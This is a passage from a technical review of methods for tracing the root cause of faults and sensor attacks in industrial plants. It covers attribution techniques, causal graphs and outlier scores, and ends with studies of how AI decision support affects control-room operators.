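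The average again combines clear successes with complete misses. In 17 of the 36 cases the method ranked every altered component in its top three, in 5 it ranked only some of them there, and in 14 it ranked none. In at least five cases, even the top ten included no altered component. The method gave the sensor AIT504 92.5% of the total attribution in one alteration of that sensor, but ranked it outside the top five in another. An operator has no obvious way to tell whether the method has found the altered components in a given case.

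Changing the length of the data window affected the result more than some changes of method did. The method found 59.2% of the altered components with 5 readings in the window and 28.7% with 200, which is well below the paper's score for ShaTS. This fits the finding about timing, because a long window contains more of the plant's reaction. The paper also tests the method on a computing system with only ten variables, where every method necessarily gets a perfect top-ten score.

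A third approach looks for pairs of variables. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, fit a factorisation machine around the detector's present input. This is a formula with a weight for each variable and one for each pair:

prediction = constant + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The 51 variables form 1,275 pairs, too many to estimate a separate weight for each. The method instead gives each variable a list of ten numbers and calculates a pair's weight from its two lists. It can then highlight a pair when the two readings matter more together than either does alone.

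On SWaT cases with several altered components, the factorisation machine had an average rank of 0.154, against 0.189 for SHAP (lower is better), but the detector had caught only eight such cases. Over all the SWaT cases it did worse than SHAP, at 0.341 against 0.291. On single alterations in WADI it reached 0.122, slightly behind LEMNA's 0.117 and ahead of SHAP's 0.154, although SHAP ranked the right component first more often. Engineers can't know in advance whether several faults are present, but when they suspect so, the factorisation machine may be worth using alongside another method.

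These scores can't be put in one ranking. The results for ordinary SHAP, which all three studies used on the same plant, show why:

| New method | What the percentage counts | New method | Ordinary SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShaTS | Cases with an altered component in first place | 67% | 29% |
| Conditional attribution | Altered components in the top three | 54% | 5.5% |
| Factorisation machine | Cases with an altered component in first place | 6.8% | 6.3% |

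SHAP put the right component first in 29% of cases in one study and 6.3% in another, so much of the difference between the studies' results comes from the set-up. Franco de la Peña and colleagues trained their detector on labelled alterations. They also cut the recording into short segments and used part of each for training and part for testing, so the detector could be trained on one part of an alteration and tested on the rest. They then averaged the scores over the whole alteration, which an operator can't do while it is still going on. The detectors in the other two rows were trained only on normal data. When ShaTS was applied to a detector of that kind, in the comparison with conditional attribution, its top three candidates included fewer than four in ten of the altered components.

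The results of Avdalović and colleagues are the most comparable to the 2024 baseline. They used the same average rank and networks of the same size, and also started from the alarm, but averaged over the next 50 steps. Their SHAP scores were 0.291 for SWaT and 0.154 for WADI, compared with the 0.214 that Fung and colleagues found with an LSTM across all three plants. Other papers use other measures, such as the "causal attribution accuracy" in *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025).

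Comparisons within one study are safer, and they suggest some progress. Conditional attribution beat ShaTS on every detector tested, and ShaTS beat ordinary SHAP. However, none of the three studies includes the plain error list, which beat SHAP at the time of the alarm in 2024, so it isn't clear how much the newer methods improve on the simplest one. The problem is certainly not solved, since when Zaki, Jafari and colleagues (2026) compared their own root-cause method with ten others on SWaT in *SFlexRCA*, the best top-five accuracy was 36.7%.

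### Can attribution find a cause at all?

These results are arguably about as good as anyone should expect. A detector trained on normal operation learns which readings go together, but not which of two related readings drives the other, and an attribution method can only show what the detector uses. Zaki and colleagues point out that a model can forecast a plant accurately without identifying the variable responsible for a failure. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* says that methods that rank variables by how strongly they deviate often fall into a "symptom-as-cause" trap.

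Conditional attribution can also highlight a variable other than the one where the fault began. When the cooled reactor's thermometer is biased, only the cooling valve looks unusual once the controller has settled. The software finds normal moments when the other readings were similar and replaces the valve's current position with its position at those moments, when it was less open. The alarm disappears, so the healthy valve gets the blame, even though the attribution is faithful to the detector.

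If this argument is correct, better attribution methods will keep improving results when the faulty component is also the one behaving most strangely, but will still fail when a controller has moved the deviation elsewhere. The 14 complete misses are consistent with this but don't prove it, since some could come from weak detectors or from the changes in SWaT between the two recordings.

The usual reply is that a list of places to check helps an operator even if the software can't name the cause, as long as the source is usually on the list, for whatever reason it was listed. With the CNN, a list of the ten variables with the largest errors included the altered component 68% of the time, compared with about 20% for ten variables picked at random in SWaT. ShaTS named the right stage of the plant in 19 of 21 cases, which may be enough to send a technician to the right building.

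Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners what they would want from such a list. Most worked in security or engineering for industrial systems, and four had used detectors based on machine learning. Each saw a sample output for SWaT and rated hypothetical versions from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The versions differed in how many of 34 variables they showed and how often they left out the real source. The table gives the average ratings, with the share of misses in brackets:

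| Variables shown | Most misses | Medium | Fewest misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A complete list of all 34 variables, which can't miss anything, scored only 2.43, so the practitioners wanted the software to narrow the search. But the lists they liked were better than any that existed. The left-hand column roughly matches the plain error list on SWaT, and the middle one the combined method. By these ratings, the combined method would be moderately useful if it showed 20 variables and less useful if it showed fewer.

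The ratings should be read with some caution, and not only because few people gave them. A 10% miss rate scored 4.14 for a list of five and 3.14 for a list of 20. The practitioners may have preferred the shorter list, or they may have rated each option against the others in the same question, since 10% was the lowest miss rate in one question and the middle one in the other. They were also judging a table in a questionnaire rather than running a plant. Several had experienced false alarms, which one called "wild goose chases", and two said that operators and organisations would be unlikely to trust a model with a high error rate.

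The reply is persuasive as long as the list is headed "check these first". A technician who sees a wide-open cooling valve on that list and finds the valve healthy will go on to ask what made it open. If the heading is "root cause", someone may force the healthy valve back instead. The list also helps only when something on it leads to the fault. A technician can test a bad sensor directly, but to trace a fault to warm supply water, they have to know that the valve's water comes from the cooling tower, which the scores don't show.

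## Adding causal structure to an explanation

An engineer can supply that missing connection as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. With an arrow from the supply temperature to the reactor's cooling valve, software can calculate how far the valve should open at the current supply temperature. If the valve has opened about that far, it is working normally and the fault lies upstream. The graph thus lets software look for the part of the plant that responded abnormally to the conditions upstream of it, whereas ordinary attribution identifies the input that moved the model's output.

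Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, worked out a general method for doing this. They give each measurement a structural equation, which in its simplest form is

measurement = normal response to its direct causes + noise term

The software learns the normal response from records of normal operation. For a new reading, it subtracts the expected response from the actual value to get the noise term, which contains everything that the direct causes don't explain, including faults.

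The method then measures how rare each value is:

outlier score = −ln(probability that a normal value is at least this extreme)

A reading scores 3 if values at least as extreme occur one time in 20, and 6.9 if they occur one time in 1,000. Applying the same formula to the noise term gives the conditional outlier score, which measures how unusual a reading is given the values of its causes.

### A thermometer on the water supply

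Suppose the plant with two cooling valves gets a thermometer on its water supply. Express every reading as a deviation from normal, in units that give the supply temperature a standard deviation of 1, and let

reactor valve = supply temperature + noise term

where the noise term also has a standard deviation of 1. The valve opens by about 3 in each of these cases:

| | Warm supply | Fault on the reactor side |
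|---|---|---|
| Supply temperature | 3 | 0.1 |
| Reactor valve | 3.1 | 3 |
| Valve's noise term | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Outlier score of supply temperature | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Outlier score of valve | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Conditional outlier score of valve | 0.1 | 5.6 |

A detector that monitors only the valve would attribute the anomaly entirely to the valve in both cases. The conditional scores distinguish a valve responding normally to warm water from one that something on the reactor side must have opened, because the water temperature was normal. The noise term can't show whether the cause was a fouled jacket, a biased thermometer or extra heat from the reaction, because it combines the effects of all three.

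Picking the strongest outlier would have worked here, but it can fail even in a system this simple. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the cause deviates by 2 and the noise term by 1, so the effect deviates by 3, or about 2.1 of its own standard deviations. The effect is therefore slightly more extreme than the cause, even though the cause contributed most of the effect's deviation.

The same paper proves that an effect is unlikely to have a much higher outlier score than its cause. If the cause scores at least c, the chance that the effect scores at least c + Δ is at most e^−Δ. In the right-hand column, the valve scores 3.3 more than the supply, which would happen at most 4% of the time in normal operation. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) extends this to the claim that weak outliers cannot be responsible for strong ones. In a controlled plant, I would apply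 the rule to a stretch of time rather than to single readings, because a controller can add up many tiny temperature errors into a large valve movement.

Janzing and colleagues also tried conditional scores on three English rivers. On 16 March 2019, the flow just below the point where the rivers meet was 9.58 standard deviations from its average, but only 2.39 from the value predicted from the upstream flows, because the high water had come from upstream. Three days earlier, conditional scores had been very high at every station. The researchers attributed this to heavy rain over the whole area, but their graph didn't include rain. In a plant, too, several mechanisms that look abnormal at the same time may share a cause that is missing from the graph.

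### Shapley values over the noise terms

When there are more than two variables, an operator wants to know how much each part of the plant contributed to a particular outlier. Janzing and colleagues use Shapley values for this, as SHAP does, but they divide the outlier score among the noise terms instead of the model's inputs. Since the supply temperature has no causes in the graph, its noise term is its whole deviation.

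For the warm supply, the software first calculates how likely a valve deviation of at least 3.1 is when it knows nothing, which is 2.8%. It then reveals the noise terms one at a time:

| What the software knows | Probability of a valve this extreme |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% |
| Supply's noise term is 3 | 46% |
| Valve's noise term is 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Both | 100% |

Each contribution is the change in the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the two possible orders. The supply gets ½ × (2.8 + 6.2) = 4.5, and the valve's own noise term gets ½ × (−2.6 + 0.8) = −0.9. These add up to the valve's outlier score of 3.6. The negative value means that conditions on the reactor side were so ordinary that they made a wide-open valve less likely. For the reactor-side fault, the supply gets −0.9 and the valve's noise term gets 4.2.

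These scores describe the plant, not the model that raised the alarm, so they aren't faithful explanations of a neural network. They can still help to check the network. If it sounds an alarm while every conditional score is low, the alarm may come from a quirk of the network.

### What a missing arrow does

Suppose the engineer forgot the arrow from the supply to the valve. With no cause for the valve's movement, the software counts the full 3.1 as the valve's own noise. It assigns the entire score of 3.6 to the reactor side and none to the supply. The supply thermometer still reads 3, but that looks like a separate fault, so a crew might clean the jacket and leave the cooling tower broken.

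A faulty sensor can lead to a wrong diagnosis even when the causal graph is correct. If the new thermometer reads 3 too high while the water is normal, the valve stays at 0. The software predicted that the valve would open by 3, so the valve's noise term is −3. Two mechanisms now look abnormal, although only the thermometer is faulty. This happens because the valve's equation uses the thermometer reading, but an error in that reading doesn't affect the valve itself. An engineer can fix this by giving the true temperature and the reading separate nodes, but then the true temperature is unmeasured again.

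### Five causal graphs of the Tennessee Eastman Process

Software can also try to learn the arrows from plant records. In *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling first trained models to tell faulty from normal operation, then used SHAP to pick the ten most influential of the 52 Tennessee Eastman variables. They ran five causal-discovery algorithms on those ten variables and the fault label. PC, FCI and RFCI test which variables remain related when others are held constant. LiNGAM uses the shape of the noise distribution to decide which way an arrow points, and NOTEARS uses optimisation to search for the whole graph at once.

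The paper describes the graphs as aligning "strikingly" with SHAP's findings, and takes this as confirmation that the cooling and stripper variables matter causally as well as predictively. The graphs agree much less about where faults begin:

| Algorithm | What the researchers highlight in its graph |
|---|---|
| PC | Stripper underflow starts a chain that reaches the fault through the reactor's cooling-water outlet temperature |
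| FCI | A two-way link joins condenser cooling flow and stripper underflow |
| RFCI | The reactor's cooling-water outlet temperature leads directly to the fault |
| LiNGAM | Stripper temperature has the strongest direct effect on the fault |
| NOTEARS | Reactor cooling flow is the main starting point |

I don't think the graphs confirm the SHAP results. The researchers had already used SHAP to choose every plant variable in them, so any variable that turned out to be central was bound to have a high SHAP rating. A real test would start from all 52 variables and check whether the same ten ended up closest to the fault. The researchers did run RFCI on all 52, but they present that graph only to show how tangled it is.

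The selection also removed useful evidence. The loss of feed A is one of the few disturbances that begin at an instrument, but none of the five small graphs could trace it there, because the ten selected variables include neither the flow of feed A nor the valve that controls it. No choice of variables would have let a graph trace warm cooling water to its source, because the plant doesn't measure the inlet temperature. PC and LiNGAM assume that no unmeasured variable affects two measured ones. FCI and RFCI allow for such variables, but can only indicate that a hidden cause may exist.

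The arrows into the fault node are odd as well. In the simulation, an experimenter switches on a disturbance and the readings change in response, so an arrow should run from the fault to the stripper temperature. The fault label also pools 20 disturbances, which have no single root cause.

Control loops are also a problem because these algorithms assume a graph without loops. The paper interprets the double-headed arrow in the FCI graph as a control loop, but in FCI's output such an arrow normally means that a hidden variable affects both of the variables it connects and that neither causes the other. The study also treats its data as static and leaves the order of events to future work.

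The prediction result is sounder. With ten variables, the neural network's accuracy stayed at 87%, and its balanced accuracy, which weights normal and faulty operation equally, rose from 65% to 71%. The ten variables are evidently enough to detect most faults, which doesn't require knowing where the faults start.

### Causal digital twins

A digital twin is a software model that runs alongside a plant and predicts how it should behave. In *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025) build one from structural equations. For every variable, the twin compares the actual reading with the value predicted from its direct causes and divides the difference by the normal spread. The result is essentially a conditional outlier score. When the combined score is high enough to raise an alarm, the twin calculates, for each variable, how much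 the combined score would fall if that variable returned to normal.

The researchers tested the approach on three industrial data sets, SWaT, WADI and HAI, and compared it with three attribution methods. One was LIME, which fits a simple model to an opaque model's outputs for inputs near the current readings.

| Method | Correct cause first | Correct cause in top five |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.8% | 76.2% |
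| SHAP | 45.2% | 79.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 48.7% | 81.6% |
| Causal digital twin | 78.4% | 96.8% |

This is a large gain. In one SWaT case, an attacker had altered a tank's level sensor. The twin ranked that sensor first, while SHAP ranked a flow meter first. Another experiment on SWaT suggests that the causal parts produced the gain. The system identified 45.2% of causes using only statistical deviations, 62.7% using only the causal graph, and 74.6% using only the predicted effects of interventions.

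The absolute figures are harder to trust. SHAP did much worse in the earlier studies on SWaT, so this set-up was probably easier. Accuracy also fell to 68.1% for the six SWaT attacks that altered sensors slowly, the ones most like ordinary drift. The data and code aren't public, so other researchers can't easily check the comparison.

Homaei and colleagues learned the graph partly from data. For each variable, their software picks at most ten candidate causes and tests them for independence. It then directs the arrows using rules about time, physics and control logic, such as that flow affects level and that a controller's output affects its actuator. They report that 90.8% of the checkable arrows in the SWaT graph agree with known physical relationships. This is weak evidence that the algorithm discovered the plant's structure, because physical rules had already helped to direct the arrows.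 Homaei and colleagues say that domain experts still need to validate the graph, and that the method assumes the structure stays the same.

### Leaving out the direction of the arrows

Software could do without causal directions, since they are so hard to learn. In *From Graphs to Gradients*, Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026) link related variables without saying which one is the cause. They define an "energy" that is low when the readings fit together normally and high when they don't. A variable's basic score is how steeply the energy changes when that variable changes slightly. Other scores measure the variable's effect across many possible plant states and its interactions with the variables linked to it.

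For the supply temperature s and the reactor valve v, a suitable energy is

E = ½s² + ½(v − s)²

The valve's score is then the size of v − s, and the supply's is the size of 2s − v. When the supply is warm (s = 3, v = 3.1), the supply correctly scores higher, at 2.9 against 0.1 for the valve. When the fault is on the reactor side (s = 0.1, v = 3), the valve scores 2.9 and the supply 2.8. The two readings are inconsistent, but the energy can't show which one is abnormal.

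Schkoda and Janzing (2025) explain why this happens and offer a partial remedy in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*. Their method needs records of normal operation and one abnormal set of readings, but no causal graph. It multiplies the abnormal readings by the inverse of the normal covariance matrix, which gives the same scores as the energy in this example. They prove that, in a linear system with a strong enough fault, only the root cause and its direct causes can get unusual scores. The software then removes any variable whose reading is normal. A supply temperature of 0.1 is normal, so only the valve remains, and the missing arrow no longer affects the result.

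In a feedback loop, this can produce only a shortlist, because the root cause's direct causes may also be its effects, which makes their readings abnormal too. A fouled jacket disturbs the reactor temperature, the valve responds, and the valve's new position affects the temperature, so both variables stay on the list. I expect a worse result once the controller has brought the temperature back to its target. The theorem assumes that influences don't cancel exactly, but the controller is designed to cancel disturbances. The temperature then looks normal, so the software removes it and leaves the healthy valve on the list.

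Schkoda and Janzing also cover unmeasured causes. In that case, the best a method can do is find the first measured variables that the fault reaches. If the supply had no thermometer, these would be the two cooling valves, which would be a good clue for anyone who knows that the valves share a supply.

Evangelatos and colleagues don't claim to recover causes either. In their SWaT example, an attacker holds a tank's level reading low until the tank overflows, and they rely on the control logic and the order of events to say what caused what. They report that the accuracy of their top-ranked variable rises to 100% as they include more of SWaT's variables, while the rival method, GNNExplainer, stays close to zero. This comparison is uninformative because even a plain list of prediction errors does much better than GNNExplainer. The rise in accuracy is also strange, because a longer list of candidates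 should make the task harder. Perhaps the smaller sets often left out the component that the attacker had altered.

### Faults that last and faults that change a mechanism

Noise terms represent a sudden disturbance better than a fouled cooling jacket. Deposits keep changing how the reactor responds to cooling water, so an equation fitted to the clean jacket will leave a new residual every minute. These residuals make one continuing fault look like a series of small, separate disturbances.

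Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, extend the approach to whole recordings. In their model, each variable's next value depends on its own previous value and those of its direct causes. The model also handles feedback loops by unrolling them in time, as a dynamic Bayesian network does. The software fits one model to normal recordings and another to data that include the failure. It then replays the failure with one variable restored to normal at one moment. If the failure disappears, that variable and moment are a candidate root cause. The researchers try only one change at a time because full Shapley values would require too many combinations of variables and times.

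They compared restoring only the noise term with restoring both the noise term and the equation. In a simulated linear system, a linear model found 29% of root causes when it restored only the noise and all of them when it restored both. For a non-linear oscillator, a neural network found 65% and 90%, respectively. In another benchmark, where the equations had changed, restoring only the noise often did nearly as well as restoring both, but in one setting it found only 27% of root causes, while restoring both found 90%.

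A mechanism can also fail in the link between two variables. In *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) let the strength of each arrow vary, and divide the outlier score among arrows as well as variables. Suppose the supply temperature deviates by 1, 2 and 3 on successive days, and the valve by 2, 4 and 6. If the arrow keeps its usual strength of 1, then 1, 2 and 3 of the valve's deviations are left unexplained. Doubling the arrow's strength explains all of them. A partly blocked valve could have this effect, because it has to open further to pass the same extra water. The software needs several readings from the period of the fault, because a single reading can't distinguish a stronger arrow from a separate disturbance at the valve.

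This method uses integrated gradients because they take much less computing than Shapley values on a large graph. The same team's newer method, SIREN (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026), also allows the normal spread of a variable to depend on its causes. That would help in a plant where the cooling valve moves more at full load than at half load. SIREN still assumes a graph without loops or hidden common causes.

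### Where the graph comes from

I think all these hybrids bring back some, but not all, of the work that opaque models were supposed to avoid. Someone has to know how the plant fits together, and Janzing and colleagues say their method doesn't solve the problem of finding the causal graph. A causal graph of measurements needs arrows, but not a list of faults or an estimate of how common each one is. For example, an engineer has to know that the two cooling valves share a water supply, but not how often jackets foul. Engineers can fit many of the equations to records of normal operation, which every plant has in abundance.

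How much time this saves depends on how long it takes to draw the causal arrows. Two oncologists who spent two years on a Bayesian network took several times as long over the arrows as over the probabilities. The arrows may take less time for a chemical plant because, unlike a tumour, it comes with drawings.

A piping and instrumentation diagram shows which vessels connect, which way the fluid flows, and which sensor, controller and valve form each loop. For the two-valve plant, it would show the most important fact, that one cooling main feeds both the reactor and the condenser. Evangelatos and colleagues used process topology and control logic to decide which SWaT variables to link. The diagram doesn't show how strong each effect is or how long it takes. It may also mislead, because effects don't always follow the flow. Janzing and colleagues note that even on the rivers, high water downstream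 can slow the flow from upstream. An engineer has to add such effects, along with any control logic that exists only in software.

Data can supply some of the missing causal structure. In *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) learn a causal graph that includes the prediction error of an opaque model, so the explanation covers the model's mistakes as well as the process. In a simulation, they disturbed one variable, X1, which influenced X2, the best predictor of the target. LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods almost never identified X1, and most of them identified X2 instead. The causal method identified X1, but it had 10,000 samples from a system with only four variables, and the disturbance was far outside the normal range. They found that the method can fail when the disturbance is small compared with the average noise, or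 when the disturbed variable has no effect on the target.

Even when the arrows in a causal graph are correct, feedback limits what software can learn from normal operating records. The supply temperature affects the valve but not the reverse, so software can learn that relationship reliably. The valve's effect on the reactor temperature is much harder to learn because feedback opens the valve when the reactor warms, so a wide-open valve goes with a warm reactor in the records. Engineers may have to move the valve deliberately and measure the response.

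Some methods don't need a full causal model. Schkoda and Janzing describe one that uses the causal graph's arrows but no equations, and another that uses neither but assumes that at most one path connects any two variables. The Tennessee Eastman plant violates that assumption because it recycles vapour from the separator to the reactor.

If an engineer isn't sure about an arrow, including it is probably safer. Weilbach and colleagues deliberately put errors into the four-arrow graph of their linear system. When they deleted one arrow, the share of root causes that their linear model found fell from 100% to 47%. It stayed at 100% when they added one wrong arrow and fell to 88% when they added two. These figures come from about 20 simulated failures in a very small system, but they fit the example of the forgotten arrow. The software can estimate from the data that an unnecessary arrow's effect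 is close to zero, but it can't estimate an effect whose arrow is missing.

Engineers can also look for missing arrows before a fault occurs. The method of Janzing and colleagues assumes that the noise terms are independent. If the graph omits the arrow from the supply to the reactor valve, the noise terms of those two variables have a correlation of about 0.7 in normal operation. This correlation shows that the graph is missing an arrow or a shared cause, and engineers can usually tell which from the piping diagram.

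## What operators gain from an explanation

A correct diagnosis helps a plant only if someone acts on it, so diagnostic software also needs testing with operators. An explanation is useful if it helps operators identify the right cause more often or sooner, take the right action, or reject wrong advice they would otherwise have followed, or if it makes their work less demanding.

These outcomes can conflict. Suppose a program diagnoses 90% of faults correctly, an operator working alone diagnoses 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. An operator who always follows the program will be quick, relaxed and right 90% of the time. An operator who could tell exactly when the program was wrong would be right 97% of the time, because the operator knows the answer in 70% of the cases the program gets wrong. If an explanation only helps people choose between their own answer and the program's, it can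 improve accuracy by at most seven percentage points over always following the program. An experiment can measure this gain only if some of the program's advice is wrong.

### A support system for a formaldehyde plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a support system on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Ninety-two volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, formed four equal groups. The first group had procedures on paper and a plain white list of alarms. The second had the same procedures, but colours on the alarm list showed which alarms were urgent. The third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI system that suggested what to do.

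After 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures, everyone faced the same three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, nitrogen stops flowing in, and the pressure drops as a pump draws methanol out. The operator has to control the nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen source itself fails, and the operator has to switch to a slow-starting backup and turn down the pump in the meantime. The third is a cooling failure that only a worker out in the plant can repair. Until the repair is done, the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating while dozens of alarms go off.

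The AI system is a Bayesian network with an opaque component attached. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built it as a dynamic influence diagram, a dynamic Bayesian network with extra nodes for the operator's choices and the cost of each outcome. Most of its probabilities came from physics. For example, the gas law gives the tank pressure from the amount of nitrogen and the space it fills. Because the network uses ranges instead of exact values, the software took 25 values from each range of the causes, put them through the equation and counted how often the result fell in each pressure range. This avoids many hours of interviews, but an expert is still needed for the probabilities that no equation covers.

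To detect a fault, the software calculates how badly the readings fit together:

conflict = ln [P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … / P(all the readings together)]

A positive value means that the readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. "Automatic control is on" and "nitrogen flow is low" are two readings that conflict in this way. The software then adds a possible fault as if it were another reading. If the value drops below zero, that fault resolves the conflict.

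In the two-valve network, the conflict is 0.29 when only the reactor valve opens wide. Adding a fouled jacket lowers it to −2.6, a biased thermometer to −2.5 and warm supply to −0.4. All three faults resolve the conflict, although the network gives warm supply a probability of only 4%, so the software needs another way to choose between them. For the formaldehyde plant's second fault, it used timing to choose. It first named the control valve as the cause, then named the nitrogen source when the flow was still wrong ten seconds later.

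The system next forecasts the plant's state for ten minutes in one-minute steps. For each action, it multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million, so an action that lowers the chance of an explosion by 0.1 percentage points is worth up to $1,000.

The Bayesian part can recommend only a range, such as a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. A reinforcement-learning agent, a neural network trained by trial and error to keep the process near its target, then picks a value, such as 5.6. If the value falls outside the range, the software ignores it. An engineer can't find out why the agent picked 5.6 rather than 5.2, but can check the diagnosis and the limits. This is a sensible way to use an opaque model because the limits keep its mistakes small.

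This approach doesn't scale easily. Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered modelling the whole plant this way infeasible, and built a separate small model for the third fault. The participants therefore faced only faults that the designers had prepared the system for.

### Faster reactions

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 25 people who had the AI system with 23 who did not. Their performance analysis covers 21 people from each group. Reaction time is how long someone took to switch the relevant control from automatic to manual, and response time is how long they took to make the main correction. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the system had no effect.

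| Average time | Without AI system | With AI system | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction, pressure control failure | 276 s | 107 s | under 0.01 |
| Reaction, nitrogen source failure | 267 s | 63 s | under 0.01 |
| Reaction, cooling failure | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Response, pressure control failure | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Response, nitrogen source failure | 361 s | 155 s | under 0.01 |

Saving two or three minutes matters when a tank is losing pressure. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the written procedures begin with troubleshooting while the AI system goes straight to the necessary action. The table leaves out response time for the cooling failure because it may not mean the same thing there. For that fault, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, replace it with how long the operator keeps the reactor from overheating or shutting down, so longer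 is better.

The paper's measure of overall performance also depends on speed, because it ranks people by how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm. On that measure, the AI group did better on the first fault, and its advantage on the second was borderline (p = 0.05). The groups showed no detectable difference on the cooling failure, which set off the flood of alarms (p = 1.00). This is disappointing, because helping operators handle such floods is the usual argument for this kind of system. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people's behaviour varied too much in the hardest task for a difference to show.

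None of these figures measures whether people knew the cause. *Managing the unexpected* defines two measures that come closer to measuring whether operators acted correctly. One is how far the operator's setting was from the middle of the range given in the procedure. The other is a grade for the plant's final state, from safe, through air in the tank and shutdown, to an imploded tank or an overheated reactor.

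*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment in which 32 graduate students used software that helped to identify the right procedure for a nuclear plant. Their errors and decision times both fell by 25%.

### Whether people understood the plant

Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that the AI system may have reduced its users' situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing and what it will do next. Experimenters questioned participants three times during each fault, and the AI group's answers scored significantly lower. The researchers suspect that people relied too much on the system, accepting its advice without working out the situation for themselves.

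That explanation is plausible, but a simpler one may be that the groups were asked different questions. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* lists differently worded questions for the AI group. They ask what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear, while the other participants' questions ask why the low-pressure alarm had gone off and what they intended to do. If the experimenters used those versions, the groups' scores are based on answers to different questions. Participants' ratings of their own awareness did not differ between the groups. Abbas and colleagues, with 47 participants in the same plant, report that awareness increased, so the system's effect on awareness is unsettled.

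Some participants relied on the system too little. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, observed that many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when time was short. Several didn't immediately notice its suggestions. Others tried to follow both, thought they saw contradictions between them, and gave up on the AI. The average for the AI group therefore mixes people who followed the system with people who hardly used it, so the effect on those who followed it, good or bad, may be larger than the table suggests.

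Simpler changes to the screen also mattered. Colour on the alarm list brought the clearest improvement in participants' own ratings. During the cooling failure, the average rating for help with priorities was 2.2 with the white list and 4.1 with the coloured one, where 1 is the lowest possible score. On-screen procedures were less successful. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures*, an experiment with 46 people, found slightly better situation awareness among those who used paper procedures. One participant in the formaldehyde plant shut the whole process down by mistake because the emergency button was the same blue as the button that closed a window.

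### Workload, pupils and pulse

The evidence that the AI system reduced workload is weak. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire with six scales, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Only frustration was significantly lower in the AI group (p = 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the test), and the overall score did not differ significantly. If the six scales were independent and the system had no effect, at least one would have a p-value of 0.02 or lower about 11% of the time.

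People can't easily adjust physical measurements to please an experimenter. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed 41 participants, 21 of whom had the AI system. They corrected each person's pupil size, pulse and skin temperature against that person's baseline, taken before the alarms or during rest.

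| Measurement | Result with the AI system | p |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | 5 to 9% smaller | 0.003 |
| Pulse | 7 to 9 beats per minute lower | 0.15 |
| Skin temperature | 0.7 to 0.8 °C higher | 0.63 |
| Skin conductance | No consistent direction | 0.29 to 0.47 |

Pupils widen when people think hard, so the researchers take the smaller pupils as evidence of a lower mental load. The other three measurements did not differ significantly. One reason for caution about the pupil result is that the analysis seems to count each person's three tasks as separate observations, which produces about 90 measurements from 41 people and makes a low p-value more likely. Another is that pupils shrink in bright light, and the AI group had an extra panel on the screen, which could also have made their pupils smaller.

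In all these comparisons, most participants were students. Experienced operators already know how their plant behaves, so they might gain less from advice and might be better at spotting bad advice, but these experiments can't show whether either is true.

### Early warning without better diagnosis

In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues directly measured whether people found the cause of a fault. The 61 participants, all chemical engineering students, watched a simulated distillation column and chose its fault from a list of six. In half of the tasks, the display predicted which alarms would go off, on average 28 seconds ahead. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong fault in the right part of the column scored 0.5.

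As with the cooled reactor, nobody could distinguish between two of the faults on the list, a loss of cooling water to the condenser and a fouled condenser, because no instrument measured the water's flow. The researchers accepted either answer as correct.

| | Without early warning | With early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 144 s | 124 s |
| Average accuracy, everyone | 0.70 | 0.65 |
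| Accuracy, 21 highest scorers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy, 20 lowest scorers | 0.46 | 0.29 |

The 20-second saving was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the small drop in overall accuracy was not (p = 0.17). Adhitya and colleagues point out that the display gave people the same information as before, only sooner, so they had no reason to reach different conclusions.

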